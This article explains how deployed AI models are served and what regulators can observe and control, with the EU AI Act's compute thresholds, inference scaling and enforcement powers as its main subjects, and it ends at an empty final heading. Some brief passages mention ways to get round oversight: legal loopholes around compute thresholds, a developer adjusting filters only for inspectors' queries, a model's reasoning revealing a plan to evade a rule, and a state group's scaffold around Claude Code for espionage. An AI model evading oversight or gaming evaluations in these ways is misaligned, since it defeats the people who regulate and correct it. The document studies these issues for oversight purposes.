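# What regulators can observe and control in a deployed AI model, compared with oversight of its training

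## How a trained model is served to users

Oversight of deployed AI models covers models already in use, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, while oversight of training covers the long computation that produces a model. A known company trains a large model once, in data centres it owns or rents. That company and others then run the finished model billions of times, in short bursts, for people the state cannot observe. Lawmakers have so far paid more attention to training. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) surveyed the main compute thresholds, the amounts of training computation above which legal duties apply, and found that none attaches a duty to running the model.

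Training produces weights, a very large set of numbers that determine how the model responds to text. Weights are stored as files, so anyone who has them can copy them to another machine, and using them does not change them. Running the weights on new text to get an output is called inference. To let users send requests and get answers, engineers add a serving layer, which includes hardware, instructions, filters, routing software, accounts and logs. Much of what a regulator might want to observe or change in a deployed model is in this layer.

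The developer, which EU law calls the "provider", trains the model. The host runs it on servers, a deployer builds it into a product or into its own work, and the user asks it questions. Ansari points out that inference separates these roles in a way that training did not, because the company that trained a model need not be the one that serves it. One company can still fill several roles. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) gives the example of ChatGPT, for which OpenAI is developer, host and application provider. Mistral's model Large, by contrast, ran on Microsoft's servers, and the language-learning company Duolingo built a product on OpenAI's GPT-4.

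### One request, from login to log

Suppose someone in Paris types a question into ChatGPT. The steps below are typical of a large chat service, though the details vary between hosts and some steps overlap.

Users usually send requests through an account. Under OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026), the company collects the account holder's name, contact details, date of birth and payment information. The browser also sends an internet address, its type and settings, and the time. OpenAI holds all of this data for its own purposes. It uses the password to check the login, the card to take payment, and the internet address to estimate a rough location and so catch unusual logins.

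Next, the application assembles the text that will go to the model. It puts the system prompt, a set of standing instructions from the host or deployer, before the user's question. It also adds earlier turns of the conversation and descriptions of any tools, such as web search. OpenAI stores the user's words as part of the account's content. Engineers record the system prompt separately, in the version history of the company's software, which they keep so that they can find and undo their changes.

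A safety classifier, a smaller AI system that flags or blocks suspect text, may then check the request. OpenAI's documentation for its programming interface, which other companies' software uses to send requests, describes one such check, a scan of incoming images and files for child sexual abuse material. OpenAI also generates abuse monitoring logs to enforce its own usage policies, and these can include prompts, responses and classifier results.

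Routing software then chooses which model will answer and on which machine. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, a router in ChatGPT picked between a fast model and a slower "thinking" model. Once a user reached a usage limit, a smaller version of each took over, according to the model's system card, the safety report that a developer publishes alongside a model. The router must also choose a machine because a big service runs many copies of the same weights. According to *Simulate Before You Scale* (2026), the routing layer assigns requests using periodic snapshots of how busy each copy is, which may be out of date by the time the software acts on them. The host collects these measurements, such as queue length and memory use, to balance its load, and they reveal little about what users ask.

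The software on the chosen machine splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and runs them all through the weights together. This phase, called prefill, produces a key-value cache, a block of intermediate numbers that saves the machine from reprocessing the whole prompt for every new token. In the next phase, called decode, the model computes a probability for each possible next token, given the prompt and the answer so far. The software picks one token, appends it and repeats the process. *LLM Inference Under Bursty Workload Distribution* (2026) explains that each round requires new cache entries only for the newest token.

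The cache is the nearest thing to a record of the computation, and it is short-lived. OpenAI may keep an encrypted copy on the machine for up to 24 hours for reuse. The computation for a single request is also hard to isolate from outside. Serving software processes many users' requests in one batch, so metering the machine would measure them together. *LLM-Emu* (2026) describes how the shape of that batch changes at every step as requests arrive and finish.

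Producing one answer takes far less computation than training a large model. By a common rule of thumb, each token takes about two FLOP (arithmetic operations on decimal numbers) for every weight in use. A hypothetical model that uses 100 billion weights would need about 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP for each token and 10¹⁴ for a 500-token answer. EU law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, which is enough for 100 billion such answers.

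Filters also work on the output. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes classifiers that follow the model's internal activity and can stop an unsafe answer partway through. OpenAI also scans certain conversations to block unsafe outputs in real time, and runs automated checks for patterns that are visible only across multiple conversations. Those pattern checks only work if OpenAI keeps some information from each conversation. After a block, the user may be able to retry the prompt on a less capable model, so that a different set of weights produces the answer.

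OpenAI classifies billing information, usage statistics and account details as system data, which by definition contains no customer content. Under a zero data retention agreement, the host does not keep a business customer's prompts and outputs. The agreement covers only content, so the host can still have evidence that the customer made a great many requests, but almost none of what it asked.

Finally, the exchange is saved in the user's chat history, where it normally stays until the user deletes it. OpenAI made every record in this process for itself or for its customer. If an authority wanted to know how many people asked about medication doses last month, someone at OpenAI would have to work it out from records kept for other reasons, provided those records still existed.

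### What can change while the weights stay the same

A company that wants its model to behave differently does not have to retrain it. In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, complained that the model had got worse. In Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company traced the complaints to three changes, all of them outside the weights:

| Change | Made | Undone or fixed |
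|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort (how long the model works on a problem before answering) lowered from high to medium | 4 March | 7 April |
| Older reasoning cleared from idle sessions; a bug made this happen at every later turn | 26 March | 10 April |
| A system prompt instruction to keep replies short | 16 April | 20 April |

The system prompt instruction had passed several weeks of internal testing, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation for two models. Anthropic's programming interface was unaffected throughout, so the same model behaved differently on the same day depending on how a customer accessed it.

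This makes it difficult to monitor a model from outside. Even with its own change history, Anthropic needed more than a week to find the cause of the clearing bug. Its internal tests did not reproduce the problems at first, and each change affected a different portion of traffic on a different schedule. An outsider would have noticed only that a model with the same name was performing worse for some users some of the time.

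A provider can change routing just as quietly. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*, OpenAI removed the router for free users and subscribers on its cheapest plan in December 2025 and made the fast GPT-5.2 Instant their default. In its release notes for February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had retired GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT, with no change for API customers. The notes also record an update to the style and quality of GPT-5.2 Instant, which kept its name.

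Some of these controls exist for safety reasons. For tasks where GPT-5.6 operates a computer, OpenAI uses the system message to set out when the model should ask the user for confirmation, partly so that it can update this policy quickly if a problem appears. Providers can also connect a model to other tools, though Stein and colleagues warn that this can expand what the model can do in ways nobody foresaw.

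Some changes happen by accident. In August and early September 2025, three infrastructure bugs degraded Claude's answers. InfoQ (2025) reported that the bugs were in the underlying infrastructure, the routing logic and the process that compiles the model's code for the chips, and that Anthropic was running the service on three hardware platforms.

A test result therefore applies to a particular combination of weights and serving layer. OpenAI ran its disallowed-content tests of GPT-5.6 without the surrounding safeguards to check the model's underlying behaviour. This is sensible to measure, but the scores come from a set-up that ordinary ChatGPT users never encounter.

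### Delivery routes

ChatGPT is the simplest case because one company handles nearly every step. The same or similar weights can also reach users in other ways, and who holds the records depends on which is used.

| Route | Who runs the weights | Who holds prompts and answers | Who can identify the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own app | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Developer's programming interface | Developer | Developer, unless it has agreed to zero retention; the customer, in its own systems | The customer; the developer knows only the customer |
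| Cloud reseller | Cloud company | Cloud company, for some models; the customer, if it switches logging on | The customer; the cloud company knows only the customer |
| Deployer's product | One of the hosts above, or the deployer | Deployer, and often the host | Deployer |
| Downloaded weights on a server | Whoever downloaded them | Whoever runs them, if they keep logs | Whoever runs them |
| Phone or laptop | The user's own device | The device | As a rule, nobody else |

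When a firm uses a model through a cloud provider, either the provider or the model's developer may process its prompts. Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS* compares two ways that Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, sells access to Claude. On Claude Platform on AWS, Anthropic operates the service, processes the prompts and sets the usage limits, while AWS checks credentials and handles billing. On Amazon Bedrock, AWS does all of these things. An investigator therefore needs to know which service a firm uses to know which company to ask for the prompts.

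AWS runs each developer's models on Bedrock in accounts that the developer cannot access, according to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*. What AWS keeps depends on the model. It stores all traffic to Claude Fable 5 for a limited period, with an exemption for some customers until the end of 2026, and shares none of it with Anthropic, according to *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. For the older Claude Opus 4.8, it retains nothing, according to AWS's *Data retention*. Customers can also turn on full logging of their own requests, which is off by default. AWS states that neither it nor the model's developer can see the resulting files.

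A deployer's product adds another party between the user and the host. The deployer knows who its users are and what the product is for, while the host may know only which business customer sent text and how much. Employers can also hold records, since administrators of a business ChatGPT account may read what their staff type into it. A product's host can also change without users noticing. Engineers at Slack, the workplace messaging company, maintained their own serving system on one Amazon service while newer models were arriving on another, and have since written about the product's move to several clouds.

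Even when a model's weights can be downloaded, a large company may still host it, since many users rent servers from a cloud provider. For Stein and colleagues, the real difficulty is private hardware, where hosts are numerous, small and scattered, and nobody can collect usage data at scale.

### Observing, controlling and compelling

Observing a deployed model means learning what it is, who uses it and what results from that use. Controlling it means changing what happens, for example by closing an account, tightening a filter, rewriting the system prompt or switching the model off. Different companies often have these two abilities. On Claude Platform on AWS, Amazon checks the customer's credentials, so it could presumably lock a customer out without having read any of that customer's prompts. On Bedrock, Anthropic requires human review for access to Claude Fable 5, but AWS carries out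 the review, and Anthropic never receives the text reviewed.

A company that hosts its own model can usually observe and control it quickly, but a regulator can do very little directly. Like any other customer, the regulator's staff can open an account, send test prompts and read what the company publishes. They cannot edit a system prompt or query a log, because the company's engineers control those systems. For anything further, the regulator has to persuade or compel the company, which can only hand over records it has kept.

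Published figures give some idea of what compulsion yields at the level of individual users. Under its government data request policy, OpenAI (2026) discloses user data to authorities only on valid legal process, or in an emergency that involves a danger of death or serious injury. For July to December 2025, OpenAI reported these requests from law enforcement and other government agencies:

| Type of request | Received | Data disclosed | Accounts concerned |
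|---|---|---|---|
| Non-content (name, email address, payments) | 224 | 146 | 307 |
| Content | 75 | 62 | 84 |
| Emergency | 10 | 1 | 1 |

ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, and requests like these, which are used to investigate particular people, reveal almost nothing about how a model behaves for everyone else. AI laws also give regulators powers over the companies themselves, but those powers too depend on the host to carry them out.

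Ansari rated twenty mechanisms for monitoring, verification and enforcement at inference, and found that fifteen rely on technology that a major provider already uses in production. This assumes that the deployer cooperates and the user has no more than medium capability. None of the twenty was adequate against a deployer with the resources of a state. One researcher made these ratings and a second rater checked seven of them, so the exact count deserves less weight than the finding that the controls depend on the deployer's cooperation.

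### Three kinds of information about use

Stein and colleagues sorted what a regulator could ask for into three categories. Their position paper has no new data, but others have adopted the categories, and they match the records described above fairly well.

Model integration and usage information covers which products contain a model, which industries buy it, and how much they use it. The paper's examples include total inference volume, volume by sector or region, and minutes of downtime. Hosts usually have this information and could compile much of it from billing data without reading any prompts, although companies may regard the breakdowns as commercially sensitive.

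Application usage information covers what people do with a product, such as screening CVs or using it as a therapist, and which tools the model can operate. It comes mainly from deployers, and privacy is a serious obstacle to obtaining it. Stein and colleagues suggest using anonymised chat logs from users who consent, but concede that people who know they are sharing their chats are a biased sample.

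Impact and incident information covers harms, near misses and wider social effects. Most of it has to come from observing the world, because the harm from an answer generally happens after the answer has left the server. But the category also includes counts of declined requests and closed accounts, which only a company in the serving chain can supply. According to the paper, a duty to report these counts might give companies a reason to detect less misuse.

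*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reviews how companies and authorities manage the risks of the most capable general-purpose models, and finds limited information in all three of the same categories. Researchers often have to reconstruct integration data from surveys, voluntary self-reports and public registries. Anthropic and OpenAI have released some anonymised statistics, but overall disclosure is limited. Application developers keep activity logs and run feedback channels inconsistently, and seldom to a common standard. The incident databases are voluntary and incompatible with one another.

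Stein and colleagues place most emphasis on linking the categories of data. In recruitment, for example, usage data might show that a few AI systems screen CVs for many employers, and incident reports might show that one of those systems marks down applicants with certain names. Only someone with both could tell that the same bias affected applicants to all of those employers. At present, the host knows how much the system is used, the maker of the recruitment software knows its purpose, and the applicant knows only that they were rejected. Ziosi and colleagues list how to collect and connect such data systematically as an unsolved problem.

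## What oversight of training sees, and what it misses after release

Hosts, deployers and users each hold part of the record of how people use a model. Training is easier to trace, because the developer runs thousands of chips together for weeks or months in one data centre or a few. In spring 2025 the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of questions and answers, put the cost of a training run large enough to trigger the EU's strictest rules for models at tens of millions of euros. Only a handful of companies were developing such models at the time.

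Ord (2025) also points out in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that training works best when all the chips are in the same data centre, while a host can easily spread inference over many sites. A government that watches the largest sites therefore has some chance of noticing that a new frontier model is being trained, although telling training from inference inside a data centre is harder. A company also has to reserve the chips before training starts, so it knows in advance roughly how much computation the run will take.

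### Counting the computation

The European Commission (2025), in its guidelines on general-purpose models, gives developers two ways to estimate training compute. One is based on the model's design. Training a large language model that uses all its weights on every token takes about 6 × P × D FLOP, where P is the number of parameters (roughly, the weights) and D is the number of training tokens. Of the six operations per parameter per token, two are for the forward pass, the same computation as in inference, and four are for the backward pass, which calculates how to adjust each weight. Many current models use only some of their weights on any one token, and for those P is the number of active parameters.

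Suppose a developer trains the earlier hypothetical model, with its 100 billion active parameters, on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (1 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This is just under the EU's line of 10²⁵.

The other method works from the hardware. The developer multiplies the number of chips, the time in seconds, the peak speed of each chip and the share of that speed it achieved. In one of the Commission's examples, a model took 370,000 chip-hours to train on Nvidia's H100, which has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second. At 50% utilisation, that is about 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. On the same assumptions, the hypothetical model would need about 5 million chip-hours, or 2,500 chips for 12 weeks. The two methods use different records, so an inspector with access to both could check whether they agree.

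Answering a question requires only the forward pass, so an answer of 1,000 tokens takes the same model 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP.

| | The training run | One 1,000-token answer |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP |
| H100 time at 50% utilisation | About 5 million hours | About 0.4 seconds |
| Number needed to equal the training run | 1 | 45 billion |

In practice chips tend to run less efficiently when they generate text, so the real time per answer would be longer.

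Training a model with P parameters on D tokens takes 6PD operations, and generating an answer of T tokens takes 2PT, so 3D/T answers take as much computation as the training run. With 15 trillion training tokens and 1,000-token answers, that is 45 billion answers. A model twice as large, trained on the same data, would give the same figure because P cancels out. Long prompts would lower it, because the machine has to process those tokens as well.

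A service that answered a billion such requests a day would use as much computation as training did in 45 days. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), an earlier version of Ord's argument, gives a rougher estimate of 10 billion answers for a model of GPT-4's class. It assumes 10 trillion training tokens and ignores the backward pass. Including the backward pass would raise the estimate to 30 billion. Commercial frontier systems apparently do tend to use more computation in deployment over their lives than they did in training.

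How that computation is divided matters to an authority. The training run is one event with a start date and a budget. In deployment, the same amount of computation is spread over 45 billion answers, nearly all of them harmless, on many machines. No single answer is large enough to be worth reporting, and the total is a poor measure of danger, because a recipe takes as much computation as weapon instructions of the same length.

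### The thresholds in law

The European Commission uses two thresholds based on training compute. Above the first, 10²³ FLOP, a model that can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video, normally counts as a general-purpose model. Its provider must keep technical documentation on the model's architecture, training process, data, computing resources and energy use, and give this to the AI Office on request. It must also inform the companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of free and open-source models can be exempt from some of these duties.

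The second line is 10²⁵ FLOP. The AI Act presumes that a model above it poses systemic risk, because it assumes the model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The provider must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm. The provider must also report serious incidents and protect the model and its hardware against theft. Open-source models above this line get no exemption.

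The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the compute threshold, or of learning that it will cross it. The guidelines add that a provider should estimate its total compute before the main training run begins, so the Commission can learn of a model before it exists. The notification must state the amount of compute to two significant figures and explain how the provider estimated it. The provider can argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can reject the argument.

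All of this depends on the developer's own estimate, and the rules on what to include are quite complicated. Fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) counts towards the total, as does the computation a developer uses to generate private training data with a model, even for samples it later throws away. Safety tests and failed experiments do not count. The hypothetical model is 10²⁴ FLOP below the threshold, so using it to write slightly more than 5 trillion tokens of private training data would be enough to put it over.

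The Commission also accepts estimates within an error margin of 30%, so an honest report of 9 × 10²⁴ could correspond to a true figure between 6.3 × 10²⁴ and 1.2 × 10²⁵. The developer's accounting may determine whether the strictest duties apply to a model near the threshold. This matters less for the largest models, which far exceed the threshold.

In 2025 France and Germany pressed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, according to the regulatory news service MLex, and experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported a revision. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) reports that an internal Commission note from early 2026 listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities. By April the Commission had still not committed to a change, although observers expected tens of models to cross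 the threshold in the coming months, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026).

In the European Commission's *Article 51*, the consolidated text as of 27 July 2026, the presumption still starts at 10²⁵ FLOP, and the Commission must amend this threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The National Law Review reported that the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act, postponed many duties for high-risk AI systems but left those for general-purpose models on schedule. The AI Office's powers to enforce the duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

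The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. The criteria include the number of users, scalability and access to tools, so deployment can affect a model's classification. The note that made the threshold review a priority listed the systemic-risk criteria among the items that could wait.

In the United States, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's SB 53, a transparency law enacted later that year, uses the same threshold, together with a revenue test, to decide which companies it covers. The hypothetical model would use only about one-eleventh of that computation.

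### More computation per answer

A compute threshold measures capability well only if capability depends mainly on training. Ord argues that this is becoming less true, because a host can also get better answers from a model, without changing its weights, by using more computation for each one. The model might write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, or make many attempts from which the software picks the best.

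AlphaGo Zero, the Go-playing program that DeepMind published in 2017, shows how much a model's abilities can depend on how it is run after training. It had a rating of 3,055, about the level of a human professional, when it chose moves with its final weights alone. Its rating rose to 5,185 when it used the same weights and searched through possible continuations before each move, while the best human players were in the low 3,000s. Anyone who had tested the program without the search would have badly underestimated what it could do.

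Go is an unusually favourable case, and the gains for language models are smaller. Ord cites research in which ten times more inference improved performance about as much as three to ten times more pre-training, the main phase of training. The improvement often levelled off after a few factors of ten. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* offers a rule of thumb, counted in factors of ten (so that 10²⁴ is 24):

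effective training compute = actual training compute + 0.7 × extra inference

With 10,000 times the usual inference, or four factors of ten, a model trained on 10²⁴ FLOP would perform like one trained on 10²⁶·⁸. By the same rule, the hypothetical model at 9 × 10²⁴, which is below the EU's threshold, would need only about 30 times the usual inference to match a model at California's threshold of 10²⁶, with no further training to report. The rule is crude, and the amount of training that extra inference can replace varies a lot between tasks. Mathematics and programming benefit most because software can check the answers.

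Offering this to everyone takes a lot of computation. At 30 times the length, each answer takes 6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, so 1.5 billion answers use as much computation as the training run. But someone with a single important question could use 100,000 times the usual computation and still need only about 11 chip-hours at the speed assumed above, compared with 5 million for training. The model might not make good use of that much, since most methods stop helping long before then, but developers have been raising the limit. OpenAI's o3 could use 10,000 times as much computation as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model.

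Heavy use of inference has some security benefits. If a model needs a lot of inference to perform well, its stolen weights are worth less, because the thief still has to pay to run them. Fewer copies can also run on the same chips. With 100 times the inference per task, a developer could use a new model on only 1% as many tasks on its first day. Ord's exception is a malicious user who needs only a few very good answers, for example on how to obtain a chemical weapon. Extra inference makes more models good enough for that purpose, including some that no threshold covers.

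Developers can also use heavy inference during training, which puts regulators in a different position. A company lets its model reason at length, trains a new model to give equally good answers without the long reasoning, and then repeats the process. AlphaGo Zero improved this way, with 25,000 games of self-play in each round. In October 2025, Ord wrote that no laboratory had yet been seen to do this successfully with language models.

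EU law counts this sort of inference as training compute, so it brings a model closer to the threshold. Ord argues that because the Act requires oversight only once a company places a model on the EU market, a laboratory could make its best model much more capable without anyone outside knowing. The Commission reads the law slightly more broadly, and says providers must notify it during development if they plan to release the model in the EU. It also generally considers a model to be on the market once a company puts it into service inside its own AI system, and the exception for purely internal use does not cover models with systemic risk. It is less clear how the Commission would learn of an internal model that its developer chose not to disclose.

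### Gains from outside the model

Inference is only one way a released model can become more capable. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "non-model gains" for improvements that do not come from advances in the base model, and sorts them into three main types.

Ord describes an effect called inference gain. One example is Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model that anyone can download. It performed about as well as larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini when it used a new method of combining its own attempts at an answer. The method required no access to a frontier developer's servers.

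Systems gain comes from what engineers build around a model, such as tools, elaborate prompts, or software that coordinates several copies (often called a scaffold). Google's Big Sleep gave a language model a code browser and a debugger, and became the first language-model agent to discover a previously unknown software vulnerability. In autumn 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex scaffold around Claude Code for a cyber-espionage campaign. A scaffold costs far less than a training run, and anyone can copy it once its design is public. But most products built on a model do not extend its abilities much, so a regulator would have to find the few that do.

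The third type, asset gain, requires something the developer's testers never had, such as classified data, specialised hardware or a government's weapons expertise. Goemans and colleagues cite research from 2023 in which specialised data sets improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in pre-training compute would. They also acknowledge that the gain is very hard to estimate, because outsiders cannot test with restricted assets. Only a few actors hold such assets, and many of those are governments.

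The paper also looks ahead to models that control robots, models that keep learning after release, and the combined effects of many AI systems interacting. Continual learning would be a particular problem for any regime that relies on tests before release, because the weights would change during use and a model that had passed its tests could later drift into unsafe behaviour.

Nine of the paper's eleven authors work at Google DeepMind, which, as a developer, has an interest in rules that make the companies building on its models share responsibility. The paper's examples do not depend on that interest, though, and several come from outside the company. The paper does not measure how much recent progress comes from gains made outside the model, and it calls for better ways to measure this.

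EU law takes account of some of this. The Commission treats a model as the same model from the start of its main training run until the end of its use, and expects the provider to assess systemic risks throughout. The Act's code of practice also requires developers to account for inference compute, as Ord notes. These duties fall on the provider, which cannot foresee everything that others will do with its model.

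A company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. For the hypothetical model, that would be 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or a further 5 trillion tokens of training. Adding a scaffold or having the model reason for longer uses no training compute, so a deployer could make the model far more capable without approaching this limit.

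Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers test what a person with a given budget could get out of a model in a given time, rather than the model's absolute limit, which is increasingly hard to find. Developers would then repeat the test whenever someone published a better scaffold or inference method. This seems sensible, since the results go out of date, but it requires somebody to keep watching for new methods after release and to pay for the extra tests.

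### Whether thresholds are worth keeping

Some critics doubted compute thresholds before inference scaling became important. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), the computer scientist Sara Hooker argued that thresholds in their existing form were likely to fail, because the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly. Smaller models often outperform older, larger ones because of better data and training methods, and researchers are poor at predicting which abilities will appear at which scale. No model then in use had reached the American threshold of 10²⁶, so the rule did not address harms from existing models.

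Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, were more sympathetic to compute thresholds but found ways around them, including fine-tuning, reusing existing models, expanding a small model into a larger one, and using extra inference. All of these can save training compute while keeping or increasing capability. The Commission's guidelines partly address this by requiring a developer that starts from existing weights to count the compute that produced them. But a developer can still train a large model, use its answers to train a small one, and leave the large model's training out of the small one's total. From the large model, the developer must count only the compute used to generate the answers, and only if those answers are not public.

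In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) defend the thresholds as a first screen because training compute correlates with capability, developers can measure it early, and outsiders can in principle verify it. They argue that it should be used to identify models that deserve a closer look, but should not by itself determine what precautions a developer has to take. The Commission takes much the same view, calling training compute "an imperfect proxy". EU law lets it correct the threshold's mistakes by accepting a provider's rebuttal or by designating a smaller model.

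This is a good defence of using the number to decide whom to question first, since hardly any other measure is available before a model exists. The defence is weaker where regulators look closely only once, because a check at training cannot detect a model that becomes dangerous a year later through somebody else's software. It also cannot help much with harms that depend on how many people use the model.

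France and Germany objected that the EU's training-compute threshold was too low and covered too many companies. Ord's argument suggests it is, if anything, too high for models that do well with extra inference. Raising it to 10²⁶ would shorten the Commission's list, but it would also remove models that could match those trained at the new threshold by using a few dozen times more computation per answer.

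Ord would keep thresholds, since the most capable models will probably still be those trained with a great deal of compute, and these models also benefit from extra inference. One option he considers is a second, lower threshold, perhaps 10²⁴ FLOP, for models trained to reason at length. Another is to rely more on capability tests that assume a generous inference budget. He writes that EU law would allow such a change but SB 53 would not. Either option would make the rules more complicated, and a company could no longer tell from one number whether they apply to it.

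One objection to Goemans and colleagues is that the base model still limits what any scaffold can achieve. Big Sleep and most other striking demonstrations used models at or near the frontier, which suggests that the companies training those models remain the best place to intervene. Goemans and colleagues accept that the frontier model may set the upper limit on capability. They reply that easily obtained models can do more than before, so more people can reach a dangerous level with them.

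*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* rejects adding deployment compute to the threshold because present thresholds regulate dangerous objects, and the new one would have to regulate dangerous uses. The same weights would be above the threshold for a customer who ran them for a week on one problem and below it for a customer who asked for a recipe. A developer could not calculate the total compute before release, and afterwards only the host would have the measurements.

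## Demanding documents and access to the model

A regulator that wants the host's measurements or other information about a model in use can start by asking the company. In the EU, the Commission, acting through its AI Office, has been able since 2 August 2026 to require providers of general-purpose models to hand over information, test the models itself and fine providers that refuse. Providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025.

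### Requests for information

Article 91 of the EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to request the documentation that the Act already obliges a provider to keep, or any additional information it needs to assess whether the provider is complying. The request must include its legal basis, its purpose, a deadline and the fines for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading reply. A provider's lawyers can reply on its behalf, but the provider remains responsible for what they send.

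Most of the compulsory documentation describes how the developer made the model. That suits oversight of training, because a finished training run does not change, so a request sent two years later should get the same answer. Questions about use mostly fall under "additional information". If the Commission wanted to know how many people asked a chatbot about medication doses last month, it would have to connect the question to one of the provider's duties. This should be possible for a model with systemic risk, because its provider must keep assessing large-scale harms while the model is in use. It would be harder for a smaller model, whose provider has far fewer duties.

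Article 91 also mentions only the provider. Anthropic, for example, could not hand over the prompts that customers send to Claude through Amazon Bedrock, because AWS does not pass them on. For the Act's transparency rules and its bans on certain practices, the AI Office supervises only some AI systems: those whose provider also made the underlying model, and those built into very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities supervise most of the rest, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The AI Office would supervise ChatGPT, for instance, while a national authority would supervise a small company's recruitment tool built on GPT.

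The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes "technical compliance dialogues" as the AI Office's first tool of choice, with formal powers kept for cases where these are not sufficient. The office held such dialogues for a year before it had any power to compel. They are quick, and companies may be more open in them, but the fine for misleading information appears to apply only to answers to a formal request.

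### What access to the model shows

*Article 92* allows the Commission to evaluate the model itself if the information gathered under Article 91 is not enough to judge compliance. It also allows an evaluation to investigate systemic risk at EU level, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts. Before an evaluation, the AI Office must consult the AI Board, where the member states are represented.

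The Act mentions only access through programming interfaces or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which came into force on 10 August, lists internal access, source code, weights, the hosting infrastructure, and the ability to inspect and modify the system's state during an interaction. Access can extend to everything the provider's own employees have, if this is appropriate to the aim of the evaluation.

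| Access | What an inspector could learn | What would stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary queries | How the service responds to a customer today, filters included | Whether the model or a filter produced a refusal |
| Queries with safeguards off | What the weights can do for someone who gets past the filters | What ordinary users encounter |
| Reasoning traces (the text a model writes while working towards an answer) | How the model approached a task, including any plan to get round a rule | Anything that influenced the answer but did not appear in the text |
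| Source code | How the software routes, filters and records requests | What the model will answer |
| Weights | How the model behaves on the inspector's own machines, and after further training | The serving layer |
| Hosting infrastructure | Which versions are running and what the host records | Why people use them |

The regulation does not explicitly mention removing safeguards or reading reasoning traces. Employee-level access should cover removing safeguards. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes how developers commonly keep "helpful-only" versions of their models for research, which comply with any request. The power to inspect the system's state seems to cover reading reasoning traces. By asking the filtered and unfiltered versions the same questions, an inspector could estimate how much of a model's safety depends on filters, which the host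 can change in an afternoon.

Weights are the most sensitive item. At two bytes each, 100 billion of them take up about 200 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. With a copy, the AI Office could test what a thief might get the model to do by training it further, without interference from the provider. But the Office would have to protect one of the most valuable files in the industry. The regulation requires outside experts to maintain appropriate security protocols throughout their appointment. In many cases, it may be wiser to test the weights on the provider's premises.

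Two other provisions could affect the results a good deal. The Commission can set minimum levels for speed and throughput. Without them, a provider could comply formally while allowing too few queries for the long, expensive tests that are needed if Ord is right about inference. The Commission can also make the provider switch off any logging of the Commission's access. A developer that could read the inspectors' questions could adjust its filters to handle those questions and no others. But without logs, the developer has no record of its own with which to check a surprising result.

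None of this access directly shows what the public does with the model. An evaluation shows how the model responds to an inspector, and the regulation's list does not mention users' conversations. Employee-level access might include them, because some employees review flagged chats, but data protection law would limit what the Commission could read. The regulation does allow for a provider to share information in "real or near real-time", and lets the Commission decide how and for how long. A live feed of usage totals would be a large change from occasional letters, but the regulation does not itself require any provider to set one up.

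The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the testing. When it checks their independence, it must consider shared ownership, staff and resources, and any contracts with a provider over at least the previous 12 months. This could complicate appointments, because the people with the most experience of testing frontier models have often worked with the companies that make them.

### Fines

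The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A provider with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million. The Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the Act's rules, fails to answer a request, gives a misleading answer, refuses access for an evaluation, or ignores a measure ordered under Article 93, which lets the Commission have a model changed or withdrawn.

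The procedure is slow. The Commission must first send the provider its preliminary findings, and the provider has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes. If fined, the provider can ask the EU's Court of Justice to cancel or reduce the fine. The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine, and each formal step in its investigation restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years. Training records may well survive that long, but most prompts will not, so the Commission needs to ask for evidence early if the dispute is about how people used a model.

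### The first requests

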